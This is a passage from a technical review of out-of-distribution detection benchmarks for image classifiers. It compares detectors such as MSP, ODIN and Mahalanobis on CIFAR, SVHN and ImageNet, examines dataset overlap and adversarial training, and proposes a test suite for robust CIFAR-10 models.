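| Outlier exposure | SVHN | 100.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Background class | SVHN | 100.0 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 58.3 | 99.8 |
| Discriminator | SVHN | 100.0 | 55.2 | 37.3 | 38.6 | 98.9 |

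All three detectors trained on SVHN separate it perfectly from CIFAR-10, but the discriminator is close to chance on CIFAR-100 and worse than chance on photographs of classrooms. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, because house numbers are so easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs that the network needs to learn only a few features peculiar to SVHN. The discriminator does better on smoothed noise, probably because it is smooth like the house numbers.

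Outlier exposure did not collapse in this way, because its score also depends on the classifier's confidence in the ten classes. But training it on house numbers barely improved its results on CIFAR-100 or classrooms, whereas training it on Tiny Images improved both by at least seven points. The benefit depends on the training outliers as well as the method. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from distances between images in feature space. They attribute much of outlier exposure's success on standard tests to overlap between the training and test outliers, and they find that it performs poorly on larger datasets, where such overlap is harder to arrange.

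The 2017 result of Lee and colleagues, who also trained on SVHN, fits this pattern.

### Where CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap

CIFAR-100 has the opposite problem, since even a person would find some of its images hard to tell from CIFAR-10's. For example, "truck" is a reasonable CIFAR-10 label for a CIFAR-100 pickup truck. *OODformer* (2021) calls CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the most challenging pair in its near-OOD tests.

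Audits have been stricter with other datasets. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because they show things like dogs and frogs that the classifier should recognise. It counts every CIFAR-100 image as an outlier because the two class lists do not overlap. The class lists alone cannot show whether individual images are ambiguous.

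*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) goes further and keeps only 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, chosen from groups such as flowers, fruit, household items and insects. It gives bears and foxes as examples of classes too closely related to CIFAR-10's dogs and cats. Unlike pickup trucks, whose label is questionable, bears clearly fall outside the CIFAR-10 classes, so a classifier that confidently calls a bear a dog is wrong. Excluding bears therefore removes hard cases that a near-OOD test is meant to include.

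Ahmed and Courville's held-out classes show how hard such clear cases can be. MSP's average precision was 49.1% when deer were the new class and 46.6% for birds, but 25.4% for dogs and 14.1% for automobiles. Chance level was 10%. The classifier was still trained on trucks when automobiles were held out, and on cats when dogs were held out. An automobile is plainly not a truck, so ambiguous labels can't fully explain why classifiers struggle with related vehicles.

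### How high a CIFAR-100 score could go

A simple calculation shows how much ambiguous images could cost. Suppose a share $c$ of the outliers receive the same scores as ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and the detector ranks all other outliers perfectly. Each comparison with an ambiguous outlier is then a coin toss, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \tfrac{1}{2}c = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

Pickup trucks make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so their ambiguity would lower a detector's score by half a point. Ten equally ambiguous classes would lower it by five points. Explaining the entire shortfall from 100% this way would require about 17 indistinguishable classes for the ordinary classifier of Augustin and colleagues, which scored 91.6%, and 29 for AT0.5, which scored 85.3%. Overlap explains at most part of either shortfall. In Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, the 1,207 in-distribution images alone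 could lower a good detector's score by six points.

Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves. They looked at 3,780 test images from the two datasets, 20 at a time, and clicked on the ones that seemed to belong to CIFAR-10. They had the ten class names but no example images, and their AUROC was 95.9%. They do not claim this is the best a person could do.

The figure is also not directly comparable with a network's, because a network gives each image a finer score than a person's yes-or-no click. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images that the person selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images that the person did not select, so an AUROC of 96% means that the two error rates averaged 4%. A person who could mark some images as doubtful might do better.

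Fort and colleagues got higher results with a vision transformer that was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with thousands of classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It reached 98.5% on CIFAR-100 with the Mahalanobis score and 97.8% with MSP. Even with the overlap between the datasets, a realistic ceiling is therefore at least 98.5%, well above most of the classifiers discussed so far. However, ImageNet-21k covers many of the objects in CIFAR-100, so they were not really new to this network, and the result does not show what a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 could achieve.

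Pre-training alone was not enough. A convolutional network with the same pre-training scored only 85.9% with MSP, lower than the ordinary classifier of Augustin and colleagues, although its CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher, at 97.5%.

Scores on the CIFAR pair vary little between training runs, which is a practical advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier five times, together with a discriminator that learned from a large set of other photographs, and scored outliers by the classifier's confidence. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on SVHN and 12.6 on uniform noise. A two-point difference between models may therefore be meaningful on CIFAR-10 but due to chance on uniform noise. The large variation on noise also fits the earlier suggestion that noise images all receive nearly the same score.

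### What audits of other benchmarks imply for CIFAR

The most careful attempt to isolate new classes uses larger images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes for classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They took the images from the parent collection, ImageNet-21K, so that the test images would look similar to the training images, and spent 26 hours checking classes and images by hand. They removed classes that contain an ImageNet-1K class or fall within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell apart from an ImageNet-1K class, such as violas, which look like violins.

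On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage of newer detectors over MSP almost disappeared. None of the eight beat MSP by as much as one point. ASH-B, which discards part of the network's internal activity before scoring an image, beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a set of photographs from a different source, but was 0.3 points worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Because these networks have learned nothing, the detectors should perform at chance. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images as outliers and classified noisy ones as in-distribution. The same check would be useful for SVHN. If an untrained CIFAR network could separate house numbers from photographs, part of its SVHN score after training would not come from what it had learned about the ten classes.

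Not all of these results carry over to CIFAR. Fort and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on CIFAR-100 by less than one point with the transformer, but by almost ten with the convolutional network. So improvements over MSP on new classes can be real, at least with some pre-trained networks.

The cleaning rules are also hard to apply to CIFAR. Wang and colleagues consider small datasets like CIFAR poorly suited to defining semantic shift because these datasets lack an explicit taxonomy. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups, but CIFAR-10 has no hierarchy. For ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues widened each known class to the broadest category that still separates it from the others. In CIFAR-10, this would plausibly turn "dog" into all canines and "cat" into all felines. CIFAR-100's foxes, wolves, lions and tigers would then be ambiguous, while its bears would remain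 outliers. Yang and colleagues also left out all living things because ImageNet's categories for them are inconsistent, and the same rule would remove about 60 of CIFAR-100's classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* keeps flowers and insects, however, so there is no agreed clean subset.

An audit in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a different fault in a document benchmark. The benchmark treated memos as outliers, but the classifier had trained on memos, and they were still in the data that defined "normal" for the detector. The detector's AUROC on memos was 32.6%, far below chance. After Balachandran removed them from that data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

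Balachandran turned this into a test for leaks. A class the model was trained on is easy to separate from other classes using labels, but a detector that learns only from normal data treats it as normal. The test flags a leak when a classifier with access to the labels has an AUROC of at least 95% and the better of two distance-based detectors is below 65%. In controlled experiments with CIFAR models, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

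Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10, with figures of 95.3% and 63.5%. That pair has no leak, and Balachandran attributes the alarm to the large overlap between CIFAR-100's many fine classes and CIFAR-10's broad ones. The test did not flag the same pair when a second network was used.

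The audit rules out one serious fault in the CIFAR tests, but it can't detect overlap between classes. STL-10, another photograph collection, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, yet it passed the audit when Balachandran used it as the outlier set. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the better detector reached AUROCs of 77% and 80% on STL-10. If a tenth of the images show a new class, a detector that caught all of those but could not tell the rest from CIFAR-10 images would score about 55%. Most of the separation must therefore come from how STL-10's images look rather than from the new class.

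### Whether appearance is legitimate evidence

One can object that none of this matters in practice, because a classifier for animals and vehicles should reject house numbers, and smooth backgrounds or unusual colours are good evidence that an image does not belong. Ahmed and Courville accept that the standard tests may have some value as a very preliminary check of reliability.

The same evidence also counts against images the classifier should accept. Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should respond to a new kind of object but not to a change of camera or image compression. On DomainNet, DeConf-C detected a change of style more reliably than a new class. It separated sketches of known classes from the training photographs with an AUROC of 84.5%, and photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of 69.8%. An engineer who used it to find new objects would get many false alarms from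 familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

Sensitivity to appearance is easier to defend when the goal is failure detection, where an outlier is any image that the classifier gets wrong. A house number is always an outlier by this definition, and a sketch of a dog is one if the classifier calls it a cat. Sensitivity to style is then useful whenever style causes mistakes. But when Yang and colleagues scored nine detectors this way, MSP was the best in every comparison. On ImageNet-OOD it reached 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the largest logit, even though the largest logit had been slightly better at finding new classes. The largest logit gave higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled, which helps it accept all familiar classes but makes it worse at catching errors.

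A filter meant to reject images from another source can therefore legitimately use their appearance. Such a filter need not use the classifier at all, so a high SVHN score is weak evidence that the classifier's confidence responds to unfamiliar objects. A low score is more troubling, because the classifier has failed to respond to a change in both content and appearance.

Augustin and colleagues' results suggest that losing sensitivity to appearance is not the only problem for adversarially trained classifiers. Compared with the ordinary model, AT0.5 lost more on CIFAR-100, where appearance helps less, than on SVHN. It was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, which may account for part of both losses. The held-out-class, DomainNet and ImageNet-OOD experiments all used ordinary networks, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from poorer object recognition and how much from reduced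 sensitivity to style.

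## How often detector rankings change in large comparisons

The top-ranked detector often changes with the choice of outliers, but it can also change with less training data, a different way of training the network, or a different rule for which images the detector should accept. Two CIFAR comparisons and a large ImageNet study help show how much each of these matters.

### Two toy datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small datasets of points in the plane to show that neither confidence nor distance is the better score in general. Their confidence score is the MSP of a linear classifier. Their distance score is the negative distance to the nearest training point, so nearby points score high. Both approaches classify the in-distribution test points perfectly on both datasets.

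In the first dataset, the two classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The decision boundary lies roughly halfway between the classes, about 5.7 from the centre of each. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, and the outliers are about 17.7 from it, so every outlier gets a higher confidence than every in-distribution point, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the outliers are about 12 from the nearest class.

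In the second dataset, one class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) plus a stray group of six near (−0.8, −0.8), and the other is a ring of fifteen points around (8, 8). The outliers are near the origin, closer to the boundary than any in-distribution point, so MSP scores 100%. But the outliers are only about 1.1 from the stray group. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.0 to 1.7 apart, and half of all points are held back for testing. Many test points are therefore at least as far from a training point as the outliers are, and the distance score falls to 32.5%.

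On the same points, scoring each input by its average distance to all training points of the nearest class raises the AUROC to 100%. Averaging over the training points of both classes lowers it to 0%, because the outliers lie between the two classes.

### Four detectors on CIFAR and SVHN

Tajwar and colleagues then trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on 16 pairs of training and outlier sets. They compared MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and their own method, POD (Pairwise OOD Detection). POD averages an image's squared feature distances to 20 training images from each class and uses the average for the nearest class.

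The main comparison used no outliers for tuning. For ODIN, this meant leaving out the input perturbation and fixing the temperature $T$ at 1,000. At such a high temperature, $e^{f/T}$ is close to $1 + f/T$, so the score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right)$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is the average logit. This version of ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average.

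No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest, beating MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. With networks trained on only a tenth of the images, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 of the 16 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

The results for the CIFAR networks show the reversals in detail. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

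| Training images | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, all | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth | CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth | SVHN | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, all | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 83.7 |

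With the full CIFAR-10 training set, ODIN is the worst of the four detectors on CIFAR-100 and the best on SVHN, though the SVHN ranking is weak evidence because only one point separates the four. With a tenth of the data, ODIN is the best on CIFAR-100 and the worst on SVHN. The differences are larger for the CIFAR-100 network. There, Mahalanobis is the best detector on the far outliers (SVHN), 7.4 points better than MSP, and the worst on the near outliers (CIFAR-10), 2.8 points worse than MSP.

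Tuning on outliers can also change how detectors rank. Tajwar and colleagues chose the ODIN and Mahalanobis settings that gave the highest AUROC on each pair of datasets. For the CIFAR-100 network, this raised ODIN from 81.2% to 96.2% on SVHN and Mahalanobis from 88.1% to 94.3%, which put ODIN ahead. Neither improved on CIFAR-10. Tuning a detector on SVHN can therefore make it look excellent there without improving it on near outliers such as CIFAR-10.

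Six of the 16 pairs use resized versions of Tiny ImageNet or LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues excluded from their benchmark because of obvious artefacts. Mahalanobis beats ODIN on all six of these pairs, but on the other ten it wins only six and loses four. So the artefacts may exaggerate its overall lead, although they do not affect the reversals between SVHN and the CIFAR datasets.

### No single winner among forty methods

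OpenOOD v1.5 supports 40 methods, including post-hoc detectors, training methods and data augmentations. It tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on the two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets listed earlier, and CIFAR-100 classifiers on the same datasets with CIFAR-10 in place of CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They tuned the detectors on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes kept out of the test, and trained each CIFAR model three times.

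No method was consistently best across the datasets compared. Five of the methods show how much the order can change. Among them, Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a background score from the Mahalanobis score, ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual an image's features are, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the last layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
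|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | not tested | not tested |

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ViM beats MSP by about four points on far outliers but loses by about five on near ones. The standard deviations over the three training runs are at most 0.6 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. MSP does better on the near group than on the supposedly easier far group.

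Outlier exposure has a large lead on CIFAR-100's near outliers but falls behind relative Mahalanobis on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training outliers, which were ImageNet photographs similar to those in Tiny ImageNet, half of the near group. This resembles the earlier finding that detectors trained on SVHN images gained little on other outliers.

Group averages can hide a failure on a single dataset. A far-OOD score of 82% could mean 82% on each of the four datasets, or 94% on three and 46% on SVHN.

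The two comparisons also report different scores for the same detector. Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 58.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100's near outliers, whereas Tajwar and colleagues measured 75.3% on CIFAR-10 alone. Both used features from near the end of the network, but one group trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and the other a ResNet-34 for 200. A detector's score may therefore depend heavily on the network.

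On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues saw a clearer effect of the training method. With ordinary training, MSP scored 83.3% on near outliers and ASH, which removes many of the network's internal activations, scored 82.4%. RegMixup, which adds blended images to the training data, raised MSP's score to 84.1% but lowered ASH's to 79.4%.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

The most systematic study of this effect is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). It compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by different methods, including adversarial training, data augmentation, self-supervised learning and recipes designed for maximum accuracy. None had been optimised for OOD detection. Because the architecture and dataset were fixed, differences between the models came mainly from the training method.

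They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every model and used eight sets of outliers in four categories:

- near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, two collections of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes
- far: photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O
- extreme: the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small greyscale clothing images of Fashion-MNIST
- synthetic: artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as a failure to notice a broken sensor

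No detector ranked near first on every model. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations between features in several layers, came second at 6.54, and its results varied less from model to model.

GRAM had been among the worst detectors in OpenOOD, with AUROCs of 58.7% on CIFAR-10's near outliers and 61.7% on ImageNet's. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original method more closely. They also used different models and outliers, so the code may not explain the whole improvement, but a detector's poor result can be partly due to its implementation.

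### Where the variation comes from

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The analysis measures how much average scores differ between models, between detectors and between outlier categories. It also measures interactions, meaning how far particular combinations score above or below the level expected from those averages.

Suppose detector A scores 90% on one model and 80% on another, while detector B scores 85% and 75%. A is five points better on both models, so there is no interaction. If B instead scores 80% and 90%, the two detectors have the same average, as do the two models. All the variation then comes from the interaction, and the better detector depends on the model. An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. If B scored 85% and 60%, A would be better on both models, by 5 points on the first and 20 on the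 second.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.2 |
| Model and detector together | 21.1 |
| Model | 9.7 |
| Model, detector and category together | 8.7 |
| Detector | 7.1 |
| Detector and category together | 5.3 |
| Model and category together | 3.4 |
| Remainder | 10.6 |

The published test statistics match an analysis of 9,408 AUROCs, one for every combination of model, detector and outlier set. The remaining variation is therefore between outlier sets in the same category, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

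The largest share, 34.2%, reflects how difficult each category is on average. It does not change any ranking, because it raises or lowers every score in a category by the same amount. Only the three interactions that involve category, which add up to 17.4%, can change rankings between categories.

By a rough calculation from the table, a little over a quarter of the variation between models with a fixed detector depends on the kind of outlier. Differences between models that persist across outlier categories correspond to 9.7% plus 21.1%, and differences that depend on the category correspond to 3.4% plus 8.7%. The same calculation gives about a third for the variation between detectors with a fixed model. Most of the variation is consistent across categories, but enough depends on the category that it is risky to choose a model or detector from a single test.

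Leaving out the near outliers reduced the share for outlier category to about 7% and raised the share for the interaction between model and detector to about a third. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that near outliers hide this interaction because nearly all detectors perform poorly on them. Part of the increase occurs because the shares have to add up to 100%. If only the category effect had shrunk, the interaction's share would still have risen from 21% to about 30%.

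The extreme outliers contribute most to changes in ranking between categories. Without MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the three interactions with category fall from 17.4% to 11.2%. Krumpl and colleagues also found that detectors often varied most from model to model on the extreme and synthetic outliers, even though these are supposed to be easy. The scores of the nine CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier also varied far more on uniform noise than on CIFAR-100.

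They suggest that a network's last layers may discard the information needed to recognise structurally simple outliers. GRAM's results on these images fit this explanation because GRAM also uses earlier layers.

### Adversarially trained ImageNet models

Fifteen of the 56 models came from an adversarial training series, ten with $l_2$ radii and five with $l_\infty$ radii. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, and AUROC averaged over all 21 detectors and eight outlier sets. A radius of zero means ordinary training.

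| $l_2$ radius | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 74.5 |

Detection became steadily worse at larger radii. With $l_\infty$ training, average AUROC fell from 87.3% at a radius of 0.5/255 to 80.3% at 4/255 and about 71% at 8/255.

The $l_2$ radii for ImageNet and CIFAR are not directly comparable. The ImageNet models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many colour values as CIFAR images, so the same average change per value has an $l_2$ length seven times as large. By this measure, the CIFAR radii of 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to 1.75 and 3.5 on ImageNet, where detection is already considerably worse. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of Augustin and colleagues' models fell by 1.5 points at a radius of 0.25 and by 5.3 at 0.5. These drops are broadly similar in size to those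 on ImageNet, although Augustin and colleagues used only MSP.

Krumpl and colleagues found that detection declined in all four outlier categories as accuracy fell below that of an ordinary model. Most models in that range were adversarially trained. Detection performance varied least on near outliers and most on extreme and synthetic ones. This suggests that strong adversarial training weakens detection of every kind of outlier, but less predictably when the outliers look nothing like photographs.

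Lower accuracy does not fully explain the decline. A model trained on images repainted in different styles had an accuracy of 60.2% and an average AUROC of 84.7%. The adversarially trained model with a radius of 3 was slightly more accurate, at 62.9%, but its average AUROC was about five points lower. At smaller radii, the difference nearly disappeared. The $l_\infty$ model with a radius of 2/255 had an accuracy of 69.1% and an AUROC of 83.4%, while a self-supervised model with almost the same accuracy had an AUROC of 84.1%.

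High accuracy did not guarantee good detection either. The most accurate of the 56 models, at 80.9%, was trained with a combination of techniques, including MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Its average AUROC was 74.3%, almost the same as that of the adversarially trained model with a radius of 5, which had an accuracy of 56.2%.

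This recipe also changed the order of detectors. On the baseline model, ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, had an FPR95 of 16.8%, much better than the 30.6% for the largest logit. On the most accurate model, ReAct was worse, at 88.6% against 77.5%. Krumpl and colleagues found that the recipe made the network's features much sparser and more compressed, removing the pattern that ReAct relies on. They did not publish the same analysis for adversarially trained models, so it is unclear whether those models fail for a similar reason.

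The choice of detector affects how harmful adversarial training appears. Among models with below-baseline accuracy, AUROC fell steeply as accuracy dropped for MSP and GEN, but only modestly for KNN, which scores an image by its distance to training images in feature space. Most of the CIFAR comparisons of robust models described earlier used MSP, and *HALO* used GEN for most methods. Some of the reported losses could therefore be specific to detectors based on confidence scores, such as MSP and GEN.

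### The effect of misclassified images

One reason for MSP's steeper decline is that it gives low scores to images the classifier gets wrong, including images from familiar classes. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of two values. For a classifier with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares outliers with correctly classified images and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured these values over all their models:

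| Detector | Correct images vs. outliers | Misclassified images vs. outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 |

If accuracy fell from 76% to 56% and these values stayed the same, MSP would lose 4.6 points, KNN about one and GRAM none. MSP is the best of the three on correctly classified images, but more classifier mistakes alone can put it last.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much classification errors matter on CIFAR. AT0.5 was 5.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary model. If MSP's gap between correct and misclassified images is also about 23 points there, the extra errors would lower its AUROC by only 1.2 points. Its AUROC actually fell by 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.8 on uniform noise, so most of the decline must have another cause.

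Whether a low score for a misclassified image is a fault depends on what the detector is for. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that every detector should be judged by failure detection, meaning that it should reject images the classifier gets wrong and accept those it gets right, even if they are blurred or stylised. They tested this standard on 45 classifiers and eight datasets.

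Leaving misclassified images out of the in-distribution set reversed one of their rankings. They compared MSP with GradNorm on an ImageNet ResNet-50, averaging FPR95 over four common outlier sets. MSP was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm when all validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.6 points better when only correctly classified images counted. The classifier, detectors and outliers were the same in both comparisons.

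FPR95 is especially sensitive to this choice. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation images, but the detector may reject only 5% of the whole validation set. Even if it rejects only misclassified images, it must accept nearly four-fifths of them. If a score ranks misclassified images low, the detector then needs a very low threshold, so it also accepts many outliers.

Across all their experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that MSP was often as good as or better than newer detectors, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on failure detection. They also found that some detectors nearly failed on one model and were the best on another, and concluded that the choice of model should be considered part of a detection method.

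### Transformers and vision-language models

Detector rankings still change with newer networks. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc detectors with a ResNet-50 but did much worse with vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis improved. When Krumpl and colleagues added four vision transformers to their study, they similarly found that detectors using distances or feature statistics performed relatively well, while those that reshape activations did not.

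Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet and compared it with a supervised vision transformer of the same size. CLIP was substantially better on far outliers, but results on near outliers were mixed. They could test only MSP and the largest logit, because most other detectors did not work with CLIP in this setting. DINOv2, a self-supervised model that needs a classifier trained on top of it, beat the supervised transformer on both near and far outliers.

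### How far the ImageNet results apply to CIFAR

Krumpl and colleagues used only ImageNet models, and the results described here from Zhu and colleagues also come from ImageNet. Applying their findings to CIFAR is an inference, and a weak one for detector rankings. Across the 19 post-hoc detectors that OpenOOD tests on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the rank correlation between near-OOD scores on the two benchmarks is only 0.28, calculated from the published averages. ASH ranks first on ImageNet and sixteenth on CIFAR-10, while KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10 and fifteenth on ImageNet. The two benchmarks also use different networks, so the low correlation is not due to the images alone.

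The evidence that strong adversarial training weakens detection transfers better to CIFAR, because the CIFAR experiments independently produced the same result. But the ImageNet study does not show which detector would work best on an adversarially trained CIFAR model, or how such a model would score on uniform noise. Its synthetic images are the closest equivalent to the noise test, and they are among the outliers whose results varied most between models.

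## How to design a test suite for robust classifiers

Researchers have largely chosen outliers for convenience. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea et al., 2024) examined 63 papers from 2015 to 2021, which often used established datasets because they were easy to collect or process. SVHN and CIFAR-100 each appeared in 57% of the papers, and Gaussian noise in 22%.

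A test suite for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model can keep uniform noise, SVHN and CIFAR-100 if each serves its own purpose and its results are reported separately.

| Part | Images | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic checks | Uniform noise, smoothed noise, plain colours, simulated camera faults | 1,000 of each | Confidence on images with no object |
| Far outliers | SVHN and textures | 26,032 and 5,640 | Response to new content and new appearance |
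| Near outliers | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both cleaned | 9,900 and about 7,800 | Response to new classes |
| Worst-case outliers | The four natural sets, perturbed | At least 1,000 from each | Whether small changes restore confidence |
| False alarms | Perturbed and corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 9,000 | Whether the detector rejects correct predictions |

### Synthetic images as pass-or-fail checks

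A software unit test checks one small function and either passes or fails. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) applied this idea to outliers. It introduced NINCO, a set of photographs checked for ImageNet objects, and synthetic "OOD unit tests" that each target a particular weakness.

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests classifiers that identify grains, nuts and other foods photographed in an industrial sorting machine. The tests include 25 types of synthetic image that imitate problems such as camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar items, the MSP detector wrongly accepted 62% of the synthetic images, about the same as for non-food objects such as glass and stones (61%). The GRAM detector accepted only 0.4% of the synthetic images. At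 least in this setting, one detector can accept images that look obviously wrong to a person while another rejects them.

Uniform noise belongs in a CIFAR-10 test suite because M0.5 and JEM-0 failed very badly on it. Smoothed noise should be a separate test because both models did much better on it. Plain colours imitate a covered lens or an overexposed sensor, and help explain failures on noise. Adversarial training may make a network blur noise into something like a grey square. If so, a network that is confident on noise should also be confident on plain grey. If it is confident only on noise, that explanation is probably wrong.

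A reasonable pass mark is an FPR95 of at most 10%. If noise images all get nearly the same confidence, as suggested earlier, the detector accepts almost all of them or almost none. Any AUROC below 95% would then mean an FPR95 of about 100%.

By this rule, outlier exposure, ACET and both RATIO models would pass on uniform noise, while AT0.5, M0.5 and JEM-0 would fail. The plain model and AT0.25 are borderline, with AUROCs of 95.0% and 94.6%. Retraining could change whether either passes, so researchers should report how many training runs passed.

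A pass on uniform noise should not offset weak results on photographs, since a detector that only measures the difference between neighbouring pixels would also pass. A failure means the classifier gives confident labels to images with no content, and it needs investigating whatever the other scores are.

### Natural outliers

SVHN and textures complement each other as far outliers. SVHN's house numbers have smooth backgrounds and clear shapes, while textures such as brick and grass have fine detail but usually no distinct object. A score that mostly responds to the amount of detail will probably do well on one and badly on the other. MNIST would be a useful third set, because the TRADES model that scored 80.1% on SVHN was close to chance on MNIST.

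The near outliers need light cleaning. Removing the pickup trucks from CIFAR-100 is enough, and leaves 9,900 images. Bears, foxes and wolves should stay as legitimate hard cases. Researchers who prefer a stricter list can report the disputed classes separately, so readers can see how much the cleaning changes the score.

Zhang and colleagues have already removed the Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR classes and set aside 1,000 images for tuning, which leaves about 7,800 for testing. Unlike CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet takes its photographs from a different collection than CIFAR-10, and they must be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector that does well on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100 may be responding to the source or the resizing, so even these two scores should be kept separate. Researchers should shrink the texture and Tiny ImageNet images with the same standard method, inspect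 the results, and publish the files, since faulty resizing made earlier versions of LSUN misleadingly easy.

### Worst-case versions

The attack should use the norm the model trained against, at both the training radius and a larger one. Two radii are necessary because ACET and GOOD100 swapped ranks on CIFAR-100 when the radius tripled. The attack should also target the detection score itself, with several random starts and at least one method that does not rely on gradients. A certified lower bound, where available, shows how far the true worst case could lie below the attacked AUROC.

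Attacks on noise are optional, and their results belong with the synthetic checks. Including noise in the worst-case average for the CIFAR-100 version of RATIO-0.25 would hide how badly the model did on attacked photographs.

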